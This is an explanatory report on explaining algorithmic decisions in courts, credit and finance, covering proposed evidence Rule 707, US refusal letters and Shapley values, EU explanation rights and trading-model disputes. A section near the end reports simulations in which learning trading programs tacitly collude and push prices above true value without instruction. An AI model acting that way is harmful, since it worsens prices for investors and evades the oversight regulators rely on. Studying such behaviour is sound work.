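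Proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's requirements to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The judiciary's advisers agreed in November 2024 to develop such a rule for evidence such as software's conclusions about DNA samples, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024). A committee voted in June 2025 to publish a draft, with only the Justice Department opposed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025). The department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the need for a new rule was speculative, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*.

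The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) then received more than 70 written comments and heard testimony at two hearings. Its chair, Furman (2026), describes the response as mixed in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

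The committee's revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The other side would have to receive advance notice. Under a draft note on black boxes, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, a court should usually find that the party offering the result has not shown it to be reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the system was trained and show, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

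So the draft would create a presumption against opaque evidence, which good testing could rebut. This is a sensible compromise if the tests resemble the case. A low average error rate on clean DNA samples, for example, should not be enough to overcome the presumption for a result from a degraded sample. The note advises judges to check that the tests resemble the case and to ask whether independent evaluators have had access to the system.

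On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to study the revised draft further instead of sending it out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that month that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee heard from panels of experts in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the speakers struggled to distinguish AI from ordinary software, and it mentions no vote on the rule. By 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) was reporting that officials were moving towards shelving the AI rules project.

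Bellin proposes a solution based on the hearsay rule, which generally keeps second-hand statements out of evidence because the other side cannot question the person who made them. Furman reports the committee's view that this rule probably does not apply to AI, since nobody can cross-examine a program.

Rule 707 would not have helped Loomis, because it would govern federal courts and his case was in a state court. Wisconsin's rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing, and the federal rules generally do not apply at sentencing or bail hearings. Legislatures, or the agencies that buy risk tools, would have to set separate requirements for those decisions.

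### Judges who ignored a readable score

The Loomis warnings are meant to stop judges from giving a risk score too much weight, but judges in Pennsylvania gave their state's score almost no weight. *Ghosting the Machine* describes the state's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which courts have had to consult since July 2020. The instrument estimates the risk of another conviction within three years of release from prison by adding up points for facts such as age, sex, prior convictions and type of offence. The total ranges from 0 to 18. Someone under 21 gets five points for age, and someone over 49 gets none.

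This is a readable model with a published list of inputs, but judges do not see the total score. The state's sentencing commission received more than 100 public submissions, most of them hostile, and removed the most controversial features one at a time. Judges now see a small box containing the words "Additional Information" if the defendant's score is low or high, and "NA" if it is in between. "Additional Information" is supposed to prompt the judge to order a background report, but it does not reveal whether the defendant scored low or high.

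For the study, Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 people, including 15 judges. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool, calling it "useless" and "a waste of time", and even firm supporters of risk assessment criticised it. Pruss attributes this mainly to organisational causes: counties had different practices for ordering background reports, the commission's changes had left the tool with little use, and judges had been poorly informed about it. The commission's own early analysis found that the tool had no effect on sentencing.

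Only 15 of the 86 judges Pruss approached took part, and they probably knew more about risk tools than most of their colleagues, so judges may neglect the tool even more often than the interviews indicate. The case also shows that publishing a readable formula is not enough if the judge sees only a two-word summary of it.

Judges who follow a risk score selectively may do more harm than those who ignore it. Pruss cites research from Kentucky, where judges overrode recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. In Virginia, judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score, although their departures from the tool also spared young people longer sentences. A court that uses a score should record each departure from it and the reason, so that an auditor can compare how judges treat different groups.

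### A specification for the courtroom

An agency that buys software for use against defendants can put four requirements in the contract. They apply to risk scores and, with some changes, to forensic programs.

| Requirement | Risk score | DNA-mixture program |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs disclosed | Every entry, with the record or interview it came from | The laboratory data, the program's version and the analyst's settings |
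| Score recomputable by the defence | A published formula that a lawyer can work through | A copy that a defence expert can run, under a confidentiality order if necessary |
| Effect of each input visible | The points for each item, and the estimated risk if that item were different | The likelihood ratio for other plausible numbers of contributors |
| Omissions stated | Relevant facts the score leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current charge | Kinds of sample on which nobody has validated the program |

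The defence should receive all of this early enough to use it. For a risk score, the court's software can print the entries, points and total on one page, so that even an overworked public defender could check them with the client. Checking a DNA program will always require an expert, so the state should pay for one for the defence when it relies on the program's result.

An agency can test the arrangement before it signs. It can give several public defenders a completed form with one wrong entry, along with the client's true record, and ask them to find the error and state the correct score. If they cannot do so in the time a real case allows, defendants will not be able to contest the score either, and the court should not use it to confine anyone.

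## Giving reasons to a person refused credit

When a US bank refuses someone a credit card, it has to tell them why. Loomis had no such right to an explanation of his COMPAS score. Congress added this duty to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976, long before lenders used machine learning. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes a Senate report from that year on the expected benefits. According to the report, lenders who knew they had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate, and refused applicants would learn where their credit was weak. The report adds that applicants might also be able to correct the mistake when a lender had acted on wrong information.

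### What a US lender has to state

Regulation B implements the Act, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the main federal agency responsible for it. A lender must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application. It can either give its reasons or tell the applicant that they have 60 days to ask for them. According to the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the reasons must be specific, include every principal one, and describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The duty applies to decisions based on a loan officer's judgement as well as those based on a model's score.

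The official comments on the regulation and the sample letters in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* show where the line falls.

| Reason in the letter | Acceptable? |
|---|---|
| "You did not reach our qualifying score" | No |
| "Our internal policies" | No |
| "Insufficient credit references", from a lender that counts only bank references | No, it must say "bank references" |
| "Length of residence" | Yes, even without saying that it was too short |
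| "Age of automobile" | Yes, if the lender scored it, even if the applicant cannot see why it matters |

The lender has to name the right factors but does not have to explain how they counted against the applicant. It does not have to give a fixed number of reasons, although the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender whose model has 200 inputs therefore has to pick a few.

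A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when a lender uses a credit score from an outside agency. The lender must disclose the score and usually up to four factors that lowered it. These factors do not replace the reasons that ECOA requires, because they explain only the agency's score, and the lender may have refused the loan for another reason, such as low income.

### Reading the reasons off a scorecard

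A lender using a points-based scorecard needs only subtraction to pick the reasons for a refusal. In an invented example, applicants need 190 points. One applicant has missed two payments in the past two years and spends 45% of her income on debt repayments. She scores 160, so the lender refuses her.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average and pick the factors where she falls furthest below it. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

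| Factor | Her points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 20 | 38 | 18 | 52 | 32 |
| Debt repayments as a share of income | 25 | 45 | 20 | 50 | 25 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 34 | 4 | 48 | 18 |
| Recent applications for credit | 40 | 36 | None | 40 | None |
| Time in current job | 45 | 40 | None | 42 | None |
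| Total | 160 | 193 | | 232 | |

Both methods pick out debt and missed payments, though in a different order. A lender using the first method could reasonably leave her credit history out of the letter, because 4 points made little difference, while a lender using the second would probably include it. So even a scorecard leaves the lender some choice, but anyone with the card and the averages can check how the lender chose.

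### Why boosted trees leave the answer open

Both of the CFPB's methods assume that each factor has a score of its own. A boosted-tree model does not work that way, because a single tree can test several factors in turn, and the effect of one factor then depends on the others. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20%, and its model produces these risks:

| Debt | Short credit history | Long credit history |
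|---|---|---|
| High | 40% | 18% |
| Moderate | 22% | 16% |
| Low | 12% | 10% |

An applicant with high debt and a short credit history has a 40% risk of default. Reducing debt from high to moderate lowers the risk by 18 percentage points for someone with a short history, but by only 2 for someone with a long one. A scorecard would give everyone the same number of points for that change.

The lender can use Shapley values to divide the responsibility among the factors, but it must first choose whom to compare the applicant with. The next table uses one reference person for each of the CFPB's two averages, whereas real software would average over many people.

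| Reference person | Their risk | Points due to debt | Points due to short history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical applicant: low debt, long history | 10% | 18 | 12 | Debt |
| Typical narrow pass: moderate debt, long history | 16% | 10 | 14 | Short history |

The main reason given for a refusal can change with the reference person to whom the applicant is compared, even when the model, the applicant and the method stay the same. If the model uses only two factors, the lender can list both, but when it has 200 inputs and the letter has room for four reasons, the choice of reference person can determine which ones the applicant sees.

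Regulation B accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two it describes. But both start from the applicant's score on each factor, and a boosted-tree model has no such scores to compare with. A lender can avoid this problem by using an additive model, whose curves give each factor's points directly. If the model also includes pairs of inputs, the lender has to decide how to divide each pair's points between them, so a little ambiguity remains.

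Caraker and colleagues found that explanations can change after a model is retrained, and Krishna and colleagues found that different explanation methods can disagree. The reasons lenders give could also have these problems. This research doesn't show how often the letters real borrowers receive are wrong, but lenders still have good reason to test their own letters before sending them.

### What remains of the guidance on complex models

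In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB said that a lender cannot lawfully use an algorithm that prevents it from giving accurate reasons. A lender therefore cannot excuse a failure to give specific reasons by saying that its model is too complicated. A footnote added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that a lender relying on them must be able to validate them, which may not be possible for less interpretable models.

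The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers lenders that explain a credit decision by ticking the nearest item on a standard checklist. If a model refuses someone because of their profession, the lender probably could not lawfully give "insufficient projected income" as the reason. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to say more than "purchasing history". The circular cites a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit had limited customers' credit partly because they shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

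Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, among 67 documents withdrawn together. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. In its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), the CFPB did not dispute what any of the documents said.

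The withdrawal had a limited effect because the circulars were never binding and mostly applied rules that are still in force. The official comments still require reasons that accurately describe the factors scored, and Appendix C still rules out ticking the closest item on the list. Neither makes an exception for complicated models, so a lender that cannot explain its model would still have to persuade a court to allow one. Lenders and borrowers have lost the CFPB's explicit statement that a model's opacity is no defence, its warning about unvalidated explanations, and its examples involving unusual data.

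The CFPB changed Regulation B in April 2026. According to the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), the new rule, in effect since 21 July, covers disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It does not cover the duty to give reasons, but the change to disparate impact makes it harder to act on discrimination, which the reasons were partly meant to prevent.

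### One letter, three uses

Suppose the applicant who scored 160 receives a letter that gives two accurate reasons, missed payments and debt relative to income. How much the letter helps her depends on what she needs it for.

She may need to correct an error. If she has never missed a payment, she knows from the letter to check her payment record. She can get a free copy of her credit report if she asks within 60 days, and in it she finds that the two missed payments belong to someone with the same name. Once the agency corrects the file, she gets 60 points for her payment record instead of 20, which raises her total to 200, enough to pass.

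If the missed payments are real, she will want to know how to improve her chances, but the letter doesn't tell her enough. She might work for a year to bring her debt repayments down from 45% of her income to 35%. The scorecard gives 45 points for anything between 20% and 40%, so her total would be 180, and the lender would refuse her again. She would have needed to get below 20%, for 60 points and a total of 195, or wait until both missed payments were more than two years old. The letter named the right factors but gave no amounts, and Regulation B doesn't require them. At a CFPB event in 2020, teams from the finance industry designed better electronic notices, and some proposed telling applicants what they could do to improve their chances.

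A person refused credit who wants to know what to change needs a counterfactual explanation that the lender has checked against its model. Shapley values are a poor guide for that purpose.

The letter is least useful for detecting discrimination. Recent immigrants often have short credit histories. Suppose the points for credit history lead this lender to refuse them twice as often as other people who are equally likely to repay. If the lender compares her with applicants who only just passed, it may not mention her credit history. Even if it does, she cannot tell from one letter whether the lender treats a group differently.

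### Discrimination that nobody intended

Until this year, Regulation B recognised claims of disparate impact, where a seemingly neutral practice harms a protected group disproportionately and without sufficient justification. The April rule removed these claims and stated that ECOA does not allow them (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). According to Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, the new comments still prohibit neutral criteria that act as proxies for a protected characteristic, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or harm people on that basis.

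A training algorithm can find a proxy for national origin without anyone intending it, just as the racial bias that Obermeyer and colleagues found in the health algorithm did not require intent from its developer. A borrower harmed in this way would now have trouble bringing a claim under ECOA. The new wording could also discourage lenders from looking for proxies, since a lender that finds one and keeps it may find it harder to deny intent.

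In May 2026 the CFPB removed the reasons for refusals from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, so outsiders will have less information too. Researchers could have used those data to compare the reasons that different groups of business owners received.

Other laws limit the effect of the April rule. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) points out that disparate-impact claims remain possible for mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and for other loans under some state laws. The rule therefore has the most effect on credit cards, car loans and personal loans in states without such laws.

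Two lawsuits may overturn the rule. Two housing and community groups filed the first in May, together with two companies that help lenders analyse their decisions, one of which sells software for finding bias in credit models. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*. The second lawsuit followed on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The rule was still in effect in early November, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026).

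### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. Article 22 generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. When the decision relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

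For years it was unclear who had to provide this information when one company calculated a credit score and another refused the loan. In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method in general terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA could have said that it had not made any decision, and the bank could have said that it did not know how the score worked.

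In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case of February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court ruled that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different data would have led to a different result might be enough.

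This is close to a counterfactual explanation, and it would have helped the applicant with 160 points more than the American letter did. The court also limited the use of trade secrecy. A company that wants to withhold information on that ground must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests in that case. National law cannot simply exclude trade secrets from the right of access.

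The European right also has gaps. The applicant has to ask for the information, whereas an American lender must send its reasons or offer to do so. Article 22 covers only automated decisions, so a lender can avoid it by having a loan officer genuinely weigh the score against other evidence.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly closes that second gap. It applies to significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, even if a person makes the final decision. Anyone who believes such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), systems that assess people's creditworthiness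 are high-risk, except those used to detect fraud.

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a law in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that systems already on the market by then will be covered only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. A bank could therefore install a model in November 2027 and avoid these duties for as long as the model was not substantially modified.

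It is less clear whether Article 86 was postponed too. It is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed duties, its original starting date was also 2 August 2026, and neither Orrick nor Lewis Silkin lists a new one. If it was not postponed, borrowers can already use it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could argue that no credit model counts as one until December 2027. Until a court or regulator settles the point, a refused borrower has a stronger case under the GDPR, which applies now.

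### A letter that a borrower can use

A lender can do better than either legal system clearly requires, at little cost if its model is readable. The applicant with 160 points could receive this:

> You scored 160 points and needed 190, for two main reasons. You got 20 of 60 points for missed payments because your credit report shows two in the past two years, both on a car loan. You got 25 of 60 points for debt repayments because you told us that you earn $3,000 a month, and your report shows monthly repayments of $1,350. If everything else had been the same, you would have passed with no missed payments, or with repayments below $600 a month. We will use this scorecard until at least June. If you send us evidence that any of these facts is wrong, we will score you again free of charge.

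She can check each fact, and she knows what would change the result.

Each refusal letter covers only one applicant, so the lender also needs records that an auditor can examine for patterns across applicants. A buyer of credit software can write all of these requirements into the contract.

| Use | What the software must provide | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting an error | The value behind each reason, its source and a new score after a correction | Correct the value and confirm that the score changes as the letter implies |
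| Improving one's chances | A realistic change that would lead to approval, and how long the offer holds | Enter the changed application into the model that made the decision |
| Detecting discrimination | Every application, score, reason and model version, linked to later repayments | Compare refusals and defaults across groups, then see whether the main reasons change with a different reference person |

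Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months. That is too short for the last test, because a borrower can default in the third year of a five-year loan. The regulation also restricts what lenders can ask about characteristics such as race, so an auditor may have to estimate each applicant's group.

A boosted-tree model can pass the first two tests, since both only require running the model again. If the main reasons for the refusal change with the reference person, the lender should give the applicant every reason that appears under either comparison. If that list is too long to be useful, the lender should switch to an additive model, which is usually almost as accurate.

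## Supervising trading and risk models in financial markets

The firm that runs a trading model needs to understand it, as do those who finance the firm and the regulators who have to limit the damage if it fails. A fund does not owe the buyer of a share its reasons for selling, whereas a lender owes a refused borrower an explanation.

Markets also react to the models that trade in them. When a fund profits from a pattern in prices, competitors copy the trade and the profit shrinks, whereas predicting pneumonia does not change a patient's lungs. Losses can also spread, because a firm that sells in a hurry pushes down the value of assets that other firms also hold, including firms whose own models are sound.

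### How long a track record has to be

Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average annual return above the return on cash, divided by the standard deviation of its annual returns. To judge whether the average could be luck, they use a t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error. A value of 2 is a common minimum. The standard error of an average over several years is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of years, so

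t-statistic ≈ Sharpe ratio × √(years observed)

| Sharpe ratio | Years needed for a t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 64 |
| 0.5 | 16 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.04 (about two weeks) |

Using monthly rather than annual data does not shorten the wait. A strategy with an annual ratio of 0.5 has a monthly ratio of about 0.14, so its expected t-statistic, 0.14 × √months, still takes 192 months, or 16 years, to reach 2. Even then, the strategy will fail the test about half the time because luck will put its measured t-statistic below 2.

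Telling when a strategy has stopped working is just as hard. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 will do worse than cash over a four-year period about one time in six. A manager who sees such a result cannot tell from the returns alone whether the pattern the strategy relied on has disappeared.

Searching through many strategies weakens the evidence further. If a firm tests 100 worthless strategies on 16 years of data, the best will typically have a t-statistic of about 2.5 and a Sharpe ratio above 0.6.

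High-frequency traders can test a strategy sooner, because one that makes small profits thousands of times a day can build a convincing record in weeks. That record is good evidence of how the strategy performs on ordinary days, but it is weak evidence of how it would perform in a crash that happens once in ten years.

A firm can also combine many weak strategies. If 100 strategies each have a ratio of 0.2 and their returns are unrelated, their combined ratio is 2, and one year is enough to test them. But if the correlation between each pair is only 0.1, the combined ratio falls to about 0.6 and the test takes 11 years. The firm has to know whether its strategies depend on the same thing, and it may not be able to tell from a few calm years of returns.

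Risk models have a similar problem. Banks commonly estimate a portfolio's value at risk, for example the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. Under the international Basel rules, a model traditionally passed without question if losses exceeded its estimate on no more than four of 250 days. If the true rate is two days in 100 and the days are independent, the model still has about a 44% chance of passing.

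### A profitable model and two accounts of its profits

A recent dispute bears on whether investors need to know where a model's profits come from. Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argue that simple models severely understate how predictable the stock market is, and that models with more parameters than observations do better. Their most striking model used 12,000 inputs to forecast the next month's US market return after training on only 12 months of data. The forecast determined how much to invest in the market.

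The model starts with 15 predictors, such as interest rates, inflation and the ratio of dividends to prices. It multiplies them by random weights, adds up the results and takes the sine and cosine of the total. Repeating this 6,000 times produces 12,000 inputs, called random Fourier features. Countless combinations of 12,000 coefficients fit 12 monthly returns perfectly, and the method uses the one with the smallest coefficients.

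In an earlier version, Kelly, Malamud and Zhou (2022) attributed the gains largely to the model's "remarkable ability to predict recessions". Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, offers a much simpler explanation. When a model of this kind has more inputs than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in its training data. Here that means the past 12 monthly returns. A month gets more weight if its predictors resemble today's, and with this many random features the resemblance is close to

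similarity = e^(−2d²)

where d is the distance between the two months' predictor values. Suppose that in a calm period the distance is 0.3 for last month and 0.8 for a month half a year ago. The similarities are 0.84 and 0.28. In a turbulent period both distances might double, and the similarities would fall to 0.49 and 0.01. The actual weights also depend on how much the past months resemble one another, but Nagel found the same pattern in them. Recent returns count most, and all the weights shrink when the predictors are volatile.

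The 12,000 inputs therefore produce something close to a momentum strategy, which buys after prices have risen, with smaller bets in turbulent times. The model tended to reduce its investment before recessions because its bets shrink automatically when the predictors become more volatile, not because it had learned to foresee recessions.

Nagel tested this by writing the momentum rule down directly and comparing it with the complex model on real and altered data. The table gives information ratios, which resemble Sharpe ratios but leave out the return from simply holding the market.

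| Data | Complex model | Simple momentum rule |
|---|---|---|
| Real data | 0.255 | 0.388 |
| Predictors with the direction of their changes scrambled | 0.228 | 0.388 |
| Returns altered so that rises tend to reverse | −0.193 | −0.432 |

Scrambling the predictors destroyed much of the information in them but barely affected the model. When Nagel altered the returns so that momentum lost money, the complex model kept following a momentum strategy. A model that had learned the pattern from its data should have stopped following that strategy.

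The first result also illustrates the square-root rule. About 90 years of data with a ratio of 0.255 should give a t-statistic of roughly 2.42, and Nagel reports 2.417. The model passed a conventional test, but even with that much data, the test could not show what the model was doing.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They centred the inputs around their averages and found that the model's forecasts closely followed the plain average of the past 12 months' returns. They also split the record in 1975. These are Sharpe ratios, with the complex model at the setting that Kelly and colleagues preferred:

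| Strategy | 1931–1974 | 1975–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex model | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Average of the past 12 months | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Holding the market | 0.46 | 0.56 |

Both timing strategies beat the market before 1975 and trailed it afterwards. Someone who knew that the model depended on the past year's average return could have watched that one pattern for signs of decay, rather than monitoring the wrong thing in the belief that the model predicted recessions.

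Kelly and Malamud (2025) reply in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings. In one of their tests, which Nagel describes, the strategy failed when they replaced the predictors with artificial ones, which suggests that the real predictors contained useful information. Nagel objects that the artificial predictors had constant volatility, so they also removed the mechanism that adjusts the size of the bets. Nagel's own scrambled predictors kept the volatility, though Nagel concedes that volatility might itself help predict returns. Part of the disagreement is about whether a model that responds usefully to volatility has learned something or just has a lucky design.

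Commercial interests are involved too. Kelly works for the investment firm AQR, and AQR's *Can Machines Time Markets?* (2024) recommends large, complex models for market timing.

Nagel, one of the critics, thinks similar models may still find real patterns when they compare thousands of shares over 30 years. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) estimates that market returns may be 10 to 20 times more predictable than existing models have shown. Laguerre (2026), in *Is sophistication a panacea?*, takes a middle position. Models with random features can usually beat a forecast of zero if the developer penalises large coefficients heavily enough. The penalty has to be larger when the signal is weak, and if the signal weakens after training, adding features makes the damage worse.

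The dispute is good evidence that investors should know the source of a model's profits. An investor who knows that a model follows momentum can expect losses when prices reverse, check whether other funds in the portfolio make the same bet, and refuse to pay a high fee for such a simple rule. But Nagel identified the momentum strategy from the published method and experiments on altered data, without replacing the complex model with a readable one. A fund's own risk staff could do the same if they have access to the model.

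### August 2007, the flash crash and Knight Capital

Most of the best-known market accidents that people cite as warnings about opaque algorithms were not machine-learning failures, and the programs involved were often simple.

In the second week of August 2007, many hedge funds that chose US shares by computer lost heavily at the same time, although the overall market moved much less. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo later simulated a basic strategy of buying shares that had recently done badly and selling those that had done well. The simulated strategy lost nearly 7% in three days and regained most of that on the fourth. They concluded that a large fund had probably sold its holdings quickly, which moved prices against every fund with similar holdings and forced some of them to sell too.

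A fund manager who understood every line of the fund's own model could still have lost money that week, because no fund could see how many others held the same shares with borrowed money. No regulator was collecting this information in a form that would have shown the danger.

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and then recovered, an event known as the flash crash. According to a report by two US regulators, an investment firm had started a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders bought some of the contracts and traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster just as genuine buyers were disappearing.

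The selling rule was simple enough to state in one sentence, so anyone who read it could have asked what would happen if panic drove up volume. The firm could have found the flaw because the rule was interpretable, but only if someone looked for it. Other causes probably contributed, and a trader in London later pleaded guilty to placing fake orders in the same futures market, including on that day. Nobody understood the market as a whole, and regulators needed almost five months to publish their reconstruction.

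On 1 August 2012, a software accident cost the US trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. A technician had installed new order-handling code on only seven of its eight servers. The new code reused a switch that had once activated an old function, so orders reaching the eighth server activated that function, which no longer tracked whether an order had been filled. It sent out millions of orders, and in 45 minutes Knight acquired about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions.

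Knight's staff did not understand what their system was doing, and their first repair made the problem worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old function there too. But the program did not learn from data, and neither feature attribution nor an additive model would have helped. Knight needed a second person to check the installation, a record of which code was running on each server, and an automatic limit on its total position.

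| Event | What people could not see | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|
| August 2007 | Other funds' positions and borrowing | A regulator's view across funds, and less borrowing |
| Flash crash | How a simple rule would interact with other traders | A price limit on the selling program, and tests under stress |
| Knight Capital | Which code was running on each server | Checks on installation and a limit on positions |

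### Trading programs that learn not to compete

Programs that learn by trial and error create a different problem, because their owners may not know what strategy the programs have learned. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated a market in which several such programs were given an asset's true value and traded on it. When all the programs trade less aggressively, they each earn more than they would by competing, because their trades don't push the price as far towards the true value. The programs often learned to trade this way, although they could not communicate and nobody had instructed them to cooperate.

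Each program used Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every market situation. After each trade it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × value of the best action in the next situation)

Here ρ is the weight on future profits, and α, the forgetting rate, is the weight on the latest experience. The program usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries a random one, less often as training continues.

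The simulated programs came to trade less aggressively in two ways. One arose when there was little random trading by others, so the price showed whether someone had traded aggressively. The programs then settled on a strategy in which a large price move triggered aggressive trading by all of them, which cut everyone's profits. Because aggressive trading by one program led to these lower profits, each program estimated that it would earn more by holding back.

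When there was a lot of random trading, the programs traded cautiously because of a learning error. Suppose a cautious trade always earns 5, while an aggressive trade earns 60 or loses 40 with equal probability, for an average of 10. A program that has accurate estimates and counts only immediate profit chooses the aggressive trade. If α, the weight given to the newest result, is 0.5, a single loss changes its estimate to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−40) = −15. The program switches to cautious trades, and as it stops experimenting at random, it may never correct that estimate. If α is 0.01, one loss lowers the estimate only to 9.5, and the program would switch only after 11 losses in a row. When every program makes the same error, they all benefit from the lack of competition.

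In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, Goldstein (2026) calls these mechanisms "artificial intelligence" and "artificial stupidity". Both make it harder for others to trade without moving the price and make prices less informative. Goldstein describes further simulations in which programs that can plan ahead jointly push a price above its true value and then sell to traders who follow momentum.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so it cannot exist without agreement or intent. This is a fair point about the word and may describe the law accurately, but investors who get worse prices lose just as much whether or not anyone planned it. Goldstein points out that regulators have traditionally looked for evidence of communication or intent, and here an investigator would find neither.

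A stronger reason for doubt is that all this happened in simulations. Dou and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept, and all their programs used the same algorithm with the same settings. Goldstein argues that the results should carry over to real markets, because a program cannot distinguish a simulation from a market and so should behave the same way in both. But real firms use different programs, change them often and face new competitors. Researchers have no data on which firms use which algorithms, so nobody knows whether this is already happening in real markets.

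Trading records alone would not settle a real case, because a firm may trade cautiously just to avoid moving prices with large orders. An investigator would probably also have to look for evidence of either mechanism.

| Evidence | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The estimated value of each action in each situation | Whether the program rates aggressive trading as worse, and after which prices this changes |
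| The forgetting rate, the exploration rate and the training history | Whether a low estimate rests on a few unlucky trades |
| A rerun in which one program has to trade aggressively | Whether the others respond with aggressive trading and later return to restraint |
| A rerun with a lower forgetting rate | Whether the programs start to compete once they remember more of their past |

The reruns matter most because they distinguish a threat from a learning error. A firm can correct a learning error by changing a setting, but a strategy based on threats may persist after that change. Reruns also work when the program uses a neural network instead of a table, with no entries to read. They require a preserved copy of each program and a realistic simulator, and an investigator may need copies from several competing firms at once.

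### What bank supervisors ask for

For 15 years, US banks managed their models under guidance called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the three main federal banking regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). It defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences from using models and advises banks to put the most effort into models that are complex and affect important decisions.

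Under SR 26-2, a bank checks a model in three ways. It assesses whether the design makes sense (conceptual soundness), compares the model's outputs with real outcomes, and monitors performance over time. Interpretability comes up in the first check. The bank may examine the theory underlying some models, while for others "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical. A bank could therefore use a model that nobody can interpret and still follow the guidance by comparing it with other models.

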